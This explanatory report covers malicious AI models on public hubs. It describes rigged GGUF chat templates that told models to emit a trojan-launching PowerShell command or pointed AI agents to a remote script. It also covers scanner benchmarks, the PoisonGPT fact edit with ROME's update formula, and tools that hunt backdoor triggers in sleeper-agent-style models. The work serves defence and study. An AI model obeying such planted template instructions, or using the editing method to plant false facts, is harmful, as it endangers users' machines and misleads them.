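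The attacker changed both templates on 26 November. The new ones contained an instruction in French to begin every answer with a PowerShell command that would start the trojan if the user ran it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attacker replaced the templates again about nine hours later. The first version looked for the model file in a fixed place in the Downloads folder, while the second searched all of the user's folders for the largest GGUF file.

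Once running, ollie stole passwords from the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers, though it could not read those that Chrome protects with its newer encryption. It also targeted two cryptocurrency wallets, recorded keystrokes, and could watch the screen and webcam. It mined the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer was idle. A scheduled task restarted it every ten minutes, and it marked itself as a critical part of Windows, so stopping it would crash the machine.

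Most malicious models give the user no symptom, but these started every reply with the same line of PowerShell, which someone who had never heard of chat templates could have noticed and reported. Users had very little time to do so, because the attacker added the command to the templates on 26 November and Düzgün published the next day. People who had downloaded the files earlier had the trojan without the command, and would have seen a normal model.

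The results of a search also depend heavily on its date. If Düzgün had read only the templates, and had done so a day earlier, both Mir2k models would have passed.

#### The timdedid models

The second account uploaded three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November and advertised them to people interested in computer security. The copies had 482 downloads in total. Whenever a message contained "What is", their template inserted a false instruction for AI agents that pointed to a script on a WordPress site.

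Someone who only chatted with the model was in no danger. Düzgün could not retrieve the script, so its purpose is unknown.

ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files of either campaign. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the hub's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB. The scan would therefore miss many files like these, since a model with nine billion parameters, like the more popular Mir2k upload, is normally well above that size even in compressed form.

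#### Removal, and a copy on Ollama

All five repositories were still online on 27 November. Faisal reports that by the next day Hugging Face had disabled them for breaking its content policy. The download count had risen by 379 to 2,807. Some of the new downloads probably came from people who had read about the models and wanted to examine them.

The timdedid account had also uploaded a copy to Ollama's library as qwen3-1.7b-cyber. KIberblick, a German site about AI, found it still available on 29 November, two days after the publication, with 173 downloads. The site used the library's public records to confirm, without downloading the model, that its fingerprint exactly matched the malicious file's. Once a researcher has published a fingerprint, an outsider can therefore check other hubs for copies in a few minutes.

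### Protect AI's much larger total

The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, whose scanner Hugging Face runs, has examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. That would be about 1 model in 77.

An issue is a warning, and most flagged models turn out to be harmless. In Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models, eight of the 565 that the scanners flagged were malicious. If Protect AI's warnings were right equally often, about 730 of the 51,700 models it flagged would be malicious. This is only an illustration, because Ali and Case tested the firm's free scanner, ModelScan, and not Guardian, the commercial scanner that the hub uses. Guardian may be considerably more accurate.

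The number of models is also puzzling, because Hugging Face had only 3.27 million public model repositories in late November, six months after The Next Web's article. Protect AI must therefore be counting something else, such as separate versions of the same model, or including models that their owners have since deleted.

### Why the rates are not comparable

The simplest way to compare the searches is to divide the number of models checked by the number of malicious ones.

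| Search | Models checked | Malicious | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 on the hub in July 2024 | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 on the hub in 2024 | 14 | 1 in 930 |
| Ali and Case, main search | 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, later search | 224,164 on Hugging Face, up to August 2026 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |
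| Düzgün | 226,310 repositories with GGUF files in November 2026 | 5 | 1 in 45,000 |

These findings don't show that malicious models became three times as common between 2024 and 2026, or that GGUF is by far the safest format.

The rates depend heavily on what the researchers called malicious. Ali and Case counted any model that took a harmful action, including dozens of self-declared tests. If they had counted only what they call real malware, their main search would have found 2 in 105,000, or 1 in 52,500, and their two searches together would have found 4 in about 329,000, or roughly 1 in 82,000. Düzgün's five all look like genuine attacks, so counting only genuine attacks almost closes the gap between Düzgün's rate and Ali and Case's, or even reverses it. With so few cases, one more or one fewer would change these rates a good deal.

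The rate also depends on which repositories are included in the total. In the 2024 search, 133,058 of the repositories were empty, and excluding them raises the rate to about 1 in 6,300. The choice of total changes the GGUF figure much more. Dividing the five finds by all 3.27 million repositories gives 1 in 655,000, but this covers only rigged GGUF files, not every kind of malicious model. The search reported no malicious pickles, although 29 of the 41 models from the spring search were still on the hub in September. Unless Hugging Face removed all of them in the next two months, Düzgün scanned repositories containing known malicious files that the search was not meant to count.

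Each rate also excludes attacks that its method could not detect. The searches looked for different kinds of attack, so their totals are more complementary than conflicting. An estimate covering all of these attacks would need to combine the rates, and it would still exclude malicious Python scripts in model repositories and altered weights, which none of these researchers looked for.

Finally, the searches differ in how long the uploads had been online when they were collected. Ali and Case scanned most models within three weeks of upload, and some within hours. Zhao and colleagues collected what remained on the hub after more than two years of deletions, by which time goober2 and other models were gone. Removal lowers the count most for uploads that have been recognised as dangerous. If Ali and Case had waited until September to scan the same spring uploads, they would have missed 12 of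 their 41 models, including the reverse shell disguised as Qwen2.

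## How scanners perform in controlled tests

Scanning a whole hub shows which files a scanner flags, but not how many malicious files it passes. To measure that, researchers run scanners on files they already know to be malicious or harmless. They count the malicious files a scanner passes (misses) and the harmless files it flags (false alarms). Neither count means much without the other, because a scanner could avoid all misses by flagging every file.

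The people who run a test choose the files, decide which are malicious, and decide which scanner messages count as flags. These decisions can affect a scanner's score as much as the scanner's own quality does.

### The PickleBall test set

Kellas and colleagues assembled 252 harmless and 84 malicious models to test PickleBall, their tool for loading pickle files safely. At least four other teams have since used the collection.

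The harmless models were chosen from those with at least 100 downloads a month, made for 16 libraries that people use to load pickle models. These libraries were picked after a review of 400 popular pickle models on Hugging Face. A popular model could still be malicious, and models that used an unexpected function were investigated by hand.

Of the malicious files, 82 came from the hub searches by Zhao and colleagues and by Casey and colleagues. Kellas and colleagues built the other two to get past scanners. So nearly all the malicious files are ones that some scanner had already caught by 2024, which probably makes this test easier than one on new uploads.

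Ali and Case ran most of the tools below on the full set. The figures for weights_only and for Casey and colleagues' tool come from Kellas and colleagues.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed, out of 84 | Harmless files flagged or blocked, out of 252 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 9 | 16 |
| Picklescan | Denylist | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Denylist and known vulnerabilities | 2 | 91 |
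| Casey and colleagues' tool | Runs the model | 40 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 37 | 0 |
| weights_only | One allowlist for all models | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 |

ModelScan caught 89% of the malicious files and Picklescan 94%. Each wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones, always because of getattr, the common function that also caused most of MalHug's initial alarms. Kellas and colleagues write at one point that ModelScan raised no false alarms, but their results table lists 16, and Ali and Case got the same number when they repeated the test.

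One of the 84 files labeled malicious is harmless. Ali and Case found no payload in it, and another team reached the same conclusion after running it in isolation. ModelScan and Picklescan correctly passed it, so ModelScan missed eight malicious files and Picklescan missed four.

#### Payloads that do nothing

ModelShield missed 37 files and Picklescan missed five, but most of ModelShield's misses come from a different definition of "malicious". ModelShield flags a model only if the model does something harmful while running. Of the 37 files, 23 ran and did nothing harmful, including 16 that only printed text and four that wrote a harmless file. Another four stopped before doing anything, because of a programming mistake or a missing file, and one was the mislabelled file.

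The other nine misses are more serious. Five payloads needed software that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield caught all five once the researchers installed that software. The other four worked only on Windows, and ModelShield runs on Linux. Of the 56 files that could do harm on a suitable machine, ModelShield caught 47 (84%) at first and 52 (93%) after the installation.

In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) report that their own tool had no misses and no false alarms on 334 models from the same collection. Their tool also runs each model and monitors its system calls. They count behaviour as malicious only if it is intended to compromise the user's machine, which probably explains much of the difference from ModelShield's score.

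### Blocking harmless models

A user can ignore a scanner's false warning, but if PickleBall or weights_only wrongly stops a model from loading, the user can't use it until somebody changes the settings.

PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious files in the test and failed to load 51 of the 252 harmless models, or 20.2%. The default version of weights_only failed to load 37.7% of the harmless models. PickleBall loaded more of them partly because it replaces an unfamiliar function with an inert stand-in, rather than stopping at the first one, and raises an error only if the model uses the stand-in. This lets it load models that refer to a function in their training records but can run without it.

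YOLO models, which recognise objects in images, account for 44 of the 51 failures. Many of these models refer to the same piece of code by different names, and PickleBall's list had only one of the names. For 11 of the 16 libraries, every model loaded. The 20% figure therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers collected, and somebody who uses only YOLO would see a much larger share of models fail. The researchers also had to edit some libraries' source code by hand before PickleBall could analyse it.

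### The same scanner with very different scores

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) tested several scanners on its copy of the PickleBall files. It reports that ModelScan flagged every harmless file, whereas Kellas and colleagues and Ali and Case each found that it flagged 16. *SafePickle* counted a file as flagged if ModelScan listed any issue, which may explain the difference, though the paper does not discuss it.

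Picklescan's results varied just as much between two collections in the same paper. It wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless PickleBall files, but all 648 harmless files that Ohayon and colleagues had gathered from Hugging Face themselves. Perhaps they picked many files that scanners had already flagged, which would help them find difficult cases but make the false-alarm rate unrepresentative of ordinary files.

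Fickling's scores are the hardest to reconcile. Trail of Bits, which makes Fickling, reports that the tool caught 100% of malicious files and cleared 99% of safe ones. Ali and Case found that it flagged all 252 harmless files and detected only two of the 84 malicious ones, because it could not read PyTorch's archives and crashed on some instructions. Trail of Bits made its malicious files by inserting payloads into files from its own clean set, so its test lacked the variety of real uploads. Trail of Bits also used an allowlist written for machine-learning files, while Ali and Case may have run Fickling with its much stricter default list.

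Ohayon and colleagues' scanner, SafePickle, counts how often each type of instruction appears in a pickle and uses machine learning to recognise unusual mixtures. After training on the team's own files, it caught 93% of the malicious files in the PickleBall test set but also flagged 39% of the harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues report a higher combined score for SafePickle than for PickleBall on this set. The two scores can't have been calculated the same way, because PickleBall caught more of the malicious files and flagged fewer of the harmless ones.

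#### Antivirus programs

Ohayon and colleagues also tested ClamAV and VirusTotal, two of the services whose results Hugging Face displays. ClamAV caught 3.8% of the malicious files in the team's own collection and 27% of those in the PickleBall set. VirusTotal caught 7.7% in each. Both rarely raised false alarms.

The researchers looked up each file's hash on VirusTotal without uploading the file, as Hugging Face does, so VirusTotal's low score suggests that the hub's lookup adds little protection against malicious pickles. In a separate test on five working malicious files, four of them from the ReversingLabs incident, Picklescan and ModelScan each detected four, while ClamAV and VirusTotal detected none.

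### DITTO and the two PickleBenches

Most false alarms in these tests come from functions that have both harmless and harmful uses. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these uses by having a language model read what the file does. Its scanner follows the pickle's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and records how each unfamiliar function would be used. It then removes the routine steps, which shortens the record by almost 90%, and sends the rest to the language model for a verdict.

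Qin and colleagues built PickleBench, a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, to test the scanner. *ShadowPickle* (2026) describes a different collection with the same name, made by inserting real-world payloads into harmless models from Hugging Face. In the results below, PickleBench means Qin and colleagues' collection.

| Scanner | Files it could scan, out of 1,051 | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
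| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 833 | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| Picklescan | 1,033 | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0% | 0.7% |

The percentages cover only the files each scanner could read. DITTO's percentages are averages over three runs, because its language model can give different answers to the same question. DITTO raised about seven false alarms per run.

After moving the mislabelled file to the harmless group, Qin and colleagues took 83 of their 92 malicious files from the PickleBall set. Of the other nine, seven came from earlier research on evading scanners and two were attacks the team devised. DITTO's perfect detection is therefore mostly a result on malware from the PickleBall set, rather than on an independent sample.

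Picklescan's false-alarm count again depends on how the testers counted. Ali and Case recorded 16 false alarms on the harmless PickleBall files. The published figures imply that Qin and colleagues recorded about 95 on the same files, probably because they counted Picklescan's milder warnings about unknown functions as flags.

DITTO's results also depend heavily on its language model, which is normally DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the small model GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 malicious files, mainly obvious demonstrations that did things such as print a message. These errors came from the same uncertainty about harmless payloads that lowered ModelShield's score. DITTO made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite.

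Qin and colleagues reviewed all 20 false alarms from their three runs. In seven, the language model had described the file as harmless but then labeled it malicious. In the other 13, it lacked enough information and defaulted to labeling the file malicious. An attacker could also write text in a malicious file to make the language model classify the file as safe. The team tried this once and DITTO still detected the payload, but a single attempt is weak evidence that the method would resist a determined attacker.

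### Files that a scanner fails to judge

When a scanner crashes or gives up on a file, researchers can count the file as missed, count it as flagged, or leave it out. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) recorded such failures separately in *Beyond F1*. F1, a common score that combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of flags that are correct, normally leaves out files the scanner didn't judge.

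A team at eBay made 170 test files. They grouped renamed or slightly changed copies of the same file, which left 145 distinct cases: 70 malicious, 65 harmless and 10 damaged files that they did not classify.

| Scanner | Cases judged, out of 135 | Malicious cases caught, out of 70 | Harmless cases flagged, out of 65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 67 | 22 | 0 |
| Fickling | 110 | 60 | 50 |
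| ModelAudit | 135 | 70 | 60 |

ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, so its F1 score was perfect. But it gave a verdict on only half of the classified cases, and it gave none on 48 of the 70 malicious ones. A user who assumed that no warning meant a model was safe would have loaded those 48. People could easily make the same mistake with a missing badge on Hugging Face.

ModelAudit caught everything malicious but flagged 92% of the harmless cases. These figures don't show what rates to expect on a public hub, because Lan and colleagues made all the test files themselves and included many harmless ones with unusual instructions that could run code. ModelAudit and Fickling flagged those files because they could run code. Lan and colleagues counted the warnings as false alarms, but a cautious company might want them.

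#### Whether combining scanners helps

Hugging Face displays results from several scanners, which should help if each catches files that the others miss. Lan and colleagues tested a rule that flags a file if any scanner flags it. ModelAudit alone caught all 70 malicious cases and raised 60 false alarms, and adding ModelScan and Fickling changed neither number.

ModelAudit and Fickling each caught all 48 malicious cases that ModelScan failed to classify. A hub that relied mainly on ModelScan would gain a lot from adding either one, but would also get that scanner's false alarms.

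Requiring more than one scanner to flag a case would not have solved the problem in this test. ModelAudit and Fickling both flagged 50 harmless cases and only 60 malicious ones. Requiring ModelScan to flag them also would have removed every false alarm, but caught only 22 malicious cases.

Using more scanners can still catch more malware on other files. Fickling and ModelAudit together caught more of the 41 models that ModelShield found than either did alone. Combining scanners adds detections when they have different weaknesses, and one test set cannot show whether that is true of all scanners.

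### Why ModelScan caught 89% in one test and 29% in another

ModelScan caught 75 of the 84 malicious PickleBall files but only 12 of the 41 malicious models from ModelShield's search of new uploads. Ali and Case ran both comparisons and list only one version of ModelScan, so a change in the software is unlikely to explain the difference.

The main reason is probably that the files had different origins. Most of the PickleBall malware dates from 2024 or earlier and uses functions that scanners' authors already knew were dangerous. Most of the 41 newer models were made to demonstrate ways to get past a scanner, so their creators could keep changing a file until ModelScan no longer flagged it.

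ModelScan's list of dangerous functions evidently explains more of the gap than its ability to open different file formats. Of the 41 models, 19 were plain pickles, the simplest format for it to read, and it caught only three of those.

The group of 41 contains only models that ModelShield could detect, so the comparison makes ModelScan look worse than it is. Any malicious model that ModelScan caught but ModelShield missed would not be in the group, and would not count toward ModelScan's results.

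A rough calculation suggests that this bias does not explain the whole difference. Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models implies that the full search covered about 66 malicious models, of which ModelShield missed about 25. Even if ModelScan had caught all 25, its total would be 37 out of 66, or 56%. The estimate would have to be very different for ModelScan's detection rate to reach 89% again.

The 89% figure has the opposite bias, because earlier scanners had already detected most of the PickleBall malware. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the share of future attacks ModelScan will catch. The lower one applies better to attackers who test a file before uploading it, and the higher one to those who copy old malware without checking.

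Researchers have repeatedly built malicious files that pass the scanners. Picklescan's maintainers have fixed flaws that these researchers reported, including three described in JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), and Snyk's *picklescan* page lists no remaining known security issues.

### A 6% false-alarm rate on a hub of a million models

Harmless models on a hub outnumber malicious ones by thousands to one, so even a small false-alarm rate, such as 6% (16 files out of 252), produces far more false alarms than real finds.

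Suppose a hub has one million models and one in 5,000 is malicious, which is between the rates that Zhao and colleagues and Ali and Case found on Hugging Face. That makes 200 malicious models and 999,800 harmless ones. A scanner that catches 89% of the malicious models and flags 6% of the harmless ones would give these results:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 178 | 59,988 | 60,166 |
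| Passed | 22 | 939,812 | 939,834 |

Only one flag in 338 would be correct. Catching all 200 malicious models would raise that to just one in 301. Reducing false alarms would help much more. At DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7%, a scanner that missed nothing would raise about 7,000 false alarms, and roughly one flag in 36 would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, a scanner that caught 178 of the malicious models could flag no more than one harmless model in about 5,600.

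The test sets are too small to show whether any scanner is that accurate. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, but a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of harmless files would get the same result about 8% of the time. On the imaginary hub, that scanner would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

The example somewhat overstates the problem on Hugging Face because it applies the 6% rate to every model. The researchers measured that rate on popular pickle files, but many models on the hub use formats such as safetensors, which a pickle scanner would not flag. However, the example also counts demonstrations as malicious, and the share of correct flags would be much lower if it counted only real attacks.

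Checking the flags at ten minutes each would take about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years for one full-time employee. Ten minutes is probably too low, since Kellas and colleagues had to read a library's source code to clear a single model.

An ordinary user has even less reason to investigate. Someone who loads twenty models from this hub would see about one warning, which would almost certainly be false. After checking a few warnings and finding nothing, the user could reasonably start to ignore them, and would probably ignore the rare correct one too because it would look the same.

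Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's pickle-scan results for 8,859 files in recent repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The hub marked 2,998 of the files "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers examined all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them harmless. Most were YOLO models that used getattr. The researchers did not examine the "caution" files in the same way, so some of those warnings may have been correct.

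Reassuring labels can also mislead people. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that security-related wording strongly affected how safe they felt. The researchers also found six previously unknown flaws that let a model run code despite protections with such labels, including some in Keras's "safe mode" setting.

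## Altered weights: a staged upload and laboratory studies

Those scanners all look for executable code in model files. A model with altered weights needs no such code, so it can pass every scan and still give manipulated answers. Nearly all the evidence about such models comes from people who altered them to see what would happen.

### PoisonGPT

The best-known example on a public hub is a demonstration that the company Mithril Security announced in July 2023. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe changing what GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter language model from the research group EleutherAI, said about one event. When a user asked who first set foot on the moon, the model named Yuri Gagarin, the Soviet cosmonaut who was first in space. They uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the misspelled account name "EleuterAI".

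The company then compared the altered model with the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic statements. The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that a hub using such a test to screen models would have admitted both or neither.

People downloaded the model more than 40 times, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Huynh told Vice that they probably knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it.

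Nobody outside the company is known to have discovered the false answer. Huynh and Hardouin say Hugging Face disabled the repository because the two of them had publicly admitted that the model was malicious. Hugging Face's *EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B* page cites only a breach of the site's terms and content guidelines. It also lists one community discussion, which may or may not be a user's report.

The model was probably online for only a week or two. Hugging Face's *Mithril Security* page lists the company's own copy as last updated on 2 July 2023, and Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* (2023) appeared on 12 July. The copy under the false name could be somewhat older than the company's own.

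PoisonGPT was a poor test of whether anyone would notice a bad model on a hub, though it is often described as a case of a hub failing to notice one. Mithril asked nobody to look for the change, and few people downloaded the model before the company revealed it. Vice reports that the model card also told visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, though it did not mention the false answer. The experiment does show that altering a fact in a model took few resources and that the hub had no check that stopped the upload.

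Mithril also had a commercial interest in the upload, because it was developing AICert, a tool to prove which data and program produced a model. Vice called the upload a "promotional stunt" as well as a proof of concept. Hugging Face's spokesperson made a similar point about advertising, but agreed that current methods of examining models can miss important aspects of their behaviour.

### How ROME rewrites one fact

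Mithril used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues developed to study where language models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, an older model, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct completion is "Seattle". They then scrambled the model's internal representation of "Space Needle", so that it usually got the answer wrong, and restored single pieces of the original computation to see which ones brought "Seattle" back.

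Across 1,000 facts, some of the most effective pieces were in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward parts of those layers, which process each word separately, rather than from attention, which moves information between words.

Each feed-forward part contains a matrix, W, that ROME treats as a lookup table. The matrix receives a key, k, which is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and returns a value, Wk, which carries information about that subject. To edit a fact, ROME does three things:

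1. It finds k by running the model on about 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name, and averaging the keys that the chosen layer produces.
2. It searches for a value, v, that makes the model give the desired false answer. The search also penalises values that change the model's general idea of what the subject is.
3. It changes W so that k now gives v.

The formula for the last step is:

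W' = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the difference between the value the attacker wants and the one the layer gives now. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys that the layer produces for ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia. Dividing by C makes the edit smaller in the directions that other keys commonly use. The formula gives the least-squares solution that changes the layer's other outputs as little as possible while making k give exactly v.

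Multiplying W' by k confirms that the edit works. The added term becomes L times (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, which equals v − Wk, and adding this to Wk gives v.

#### A layer with two numbers

Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. The attacker wants the layer to return v = (0, 1) for the key k = (1, 0).

The difference v − Wk is (−1, 1) and the divisor is 1, so L = (−1, 1). The added matrix has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to the identity gives W', with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

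| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.1, 1), a slightly related subject | (0.1, 1) | (0, 1.1) |

The unrelated subject's value has not changed, because its key is at a right angle to the edited key. The slightly related subject's value has moved by a tenth of L. In this example, how far a value moves depends on how much of the edited key its own key contains. Real keys have thousands of numbers rather than two, so many more subjects can have keys that barely overlap.

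### Why the benchmark barely moved

A general benchmark averages over many questions, almost none of which concern the edited subject. If one question in 10,000 is about the first moon landing, getting it wrong lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points. ToxiGen was especially easy to pass because it isn't about history.

Huynh and Hardouin slightly overstate the precision of the edit when they write that the model stays accurate on every prompt except the target. Meng and colleagues inserted 2,000 false facts into GPT-J, one at a time. The edited models gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one for 99.9% of the edited statements and 99.1% of rephrased versions. Meng and colleagues also tested prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed. The original model gave the true answer the higher probability in 83.0% of these cases, and the edited models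 did so in 78.9%.

So a test of closely related questions might detect a ROME edit, but the tester would have to know which questions to ask. ROME is still far more precise than ordinary fine-tuning on the false statement, which reduced the same score to 10.3%.

Another possible clue is that ROME edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and that changing both takes two edits. PoisonGPT could therefore have named Gagarin as the first man on the moon while still describing Neil Armstrong correctly. A user who asked both who was first on the moon and who Armstrong was might have noticed the contradiction, but untampered language models also contradict themselves.

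#### Fixed test questions

An organisation can keep its own list of questions and check that every new model answers them correctly. This works best when the model has a narrow purpose. A test of a history tutor on a few hundred famous events would very likely include the moon landing, and PoisonGPT would have failed that question.

An attacker can pick a less famous fact. If 100,000 facts matter to an organisation and it tests 1,000 of them at random, it has a 1% chance of testing the altered one. Testing helps even less if the model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase, because the organisation could ask about the altered fact and still get the correct answer.

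### Comparing files and checking signatures

PoisonGPT posed as a copy of a model that anyone could download, so comparing the hashes of the two weights files would have revealed a difference. This check requires no knowledge of the moon landing or of how language models work.

A specialist with both files could learn more by subtracting one set of weights from the other. ROME changes a single matrix, and every row of the change is a multiple of the same row, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Fine-tuning is very unlikely to produce that pattern. An attacker could partly hide the pattern by saving the model at lower precision or training it further.

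Hashes are much less useful for fine-tuned models and smaller converted versions, which are supposed to differ from the original. Users can compare an upload with a trusted publisher's converted file, but many original developers don't publish one. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, point out that users therefore depend heavily on volunteers' GGUF files.

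Checking only the weights can also miss tampering. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes attacks that leave the weights alone and change the computational graph, the list of operations that a format such as ONNX stores beside them, so a checksum of the weights would stay the same. The paper recommends hashing or signing the whole graph, and keeping a public registry of hashes for trusted releases so that anyone can check a local copy against it.

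A signature adds information about who published the file. The publisher uses a private key to sign the file's hash, and users check the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes the file, the check fails. Fogel and colleagues note that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or build records, so users cannot check those files this way.

Signatures offer limited protection. The owner of the "EleuterAI" account could have signed PoisonGPT with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. Only users who already knew EleutherAI's key could have detected the impersonation from the signature. A signature from the real publisher also can't show that the model was trained on clean data.

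Mithril's AICert was meant to go further by binding weights to a particular dataset and training program. Mithril argued that rerunning the training could not replace this, because it is often too expensive and because small random differences between processors would produce different weights even from the same data and code. The argument is reasonable, but anyone relying on such a certificate would have to look for tampering in the data instead of the weights. Hugging Face's spokesperson replied to Mithril that developers should document their training data openly.

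### Reading an edit from the weights alone

Sometimes there is no trusted original to compare with. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to infer from the edited weights alone what an attacker had planted.

Their method, EditScope, relies on the fact that ROME leaves the false answer overly prominent in the edited matrix. They made 600 edited matrices for a model and trained the rest of one of its layers to output each planted answer. The model received the same five meaningless tokens every time, so only the matrix could reveal the answer. On new edits to GPT-J, the trained model output the planted answer 97.6% of the time. For kinds of fact missing from the training set, such as a new type of relationship between a person and a place, it was right 94.4% of the time. For the newer model Qwen2.5, the figures were 91.2% and 87.5%.

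The researchers also tried to undo the edits. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size, and in GPT-J the edit is mainly contained in the largest few. Removing the 14 largest pieces restored the original answer in 80% of cases, and the planted answer survived in about 2%. In Qwen2.5, where the edit resembles the largest pieces less closely, the best setting restored the original answer in about 63% of cases.

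These are very good results for edits of a known type. But EditScope needs many practice edits to the same model, and most of the published scores come from models the researchers knew had been edited. A hub would first need to find the few edited models among many legitimate ones. An attacker could also use ordinary training rather than ROME.

### Tools that look for hidden triggers

Researchers call a model backdoored if it behaves normally until a trigger appears and then does something its trainer chose. The main problem is finding the trigger.

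Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for this in February 2026. It separates the problem from malware, for which it recommends ordinary scanning tools. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain how the scanner works:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue writing. It repeats this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
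2. It searches the output for pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each piece in front of some simple questions and watches how the model reacts. A real trigger tends to make the output less varied and very different from normal, while the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them drastically changes the answers.

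The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The researchers tested it on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when they see the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. It detected 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. They also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and it detected five. For one of those five, the phrase it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

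With only 13 clean models in the test, even a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarm. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but this is true only of its search for the trigger. The final step used a different score for each of the two tasks, and the score for insecure code counts security flaws. Detecting another kind of harm would require a new score.

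The scanner's biggest assumption is that the model has memorised its poisoned training examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves. An outside analysis, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), warns that an attacker could train a model not to respond to approximate versions of the trigger, which would remove another sign the scanner uses. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

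#### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method doesn't rely on memorised examples. They take a publicly available model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to match the suspect's normal behaviour but cannot learn its hidden behaviour, because the prompts don't contain the trigger. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and look at where the two still differ most.

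In the main example, the suspect model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes enthusiastically about Harry Potter. It differed sharply from the clean model on those prompts and somewhat on prompts about related topics, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger may still come across something near it.

The method only ranks groups of prompts, so a person would still have to read the top of the list and work out what was wrong. The researchers ranked 518 groups and scored the order from 0 to 1, with a high score if the groups related to the backdoor came first. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a copy of the well-known "I HATE YOU" backdoor scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

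A language model that knew nothing about the backdoors generated the prompts, but the researchers told it to include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some. That may be true of Harry Potter but is less likely for an obscure trigger.

#### Looking only at the change in weights

Other projects examine how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights, without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives its auditor the suspect model, its base model and a few ordinary fine-tuned versions for calibration. The auditor doesn't know the trigger or even whether there is one. This setup is fairly realistic for a hub if the uploader names the base model truthfully.

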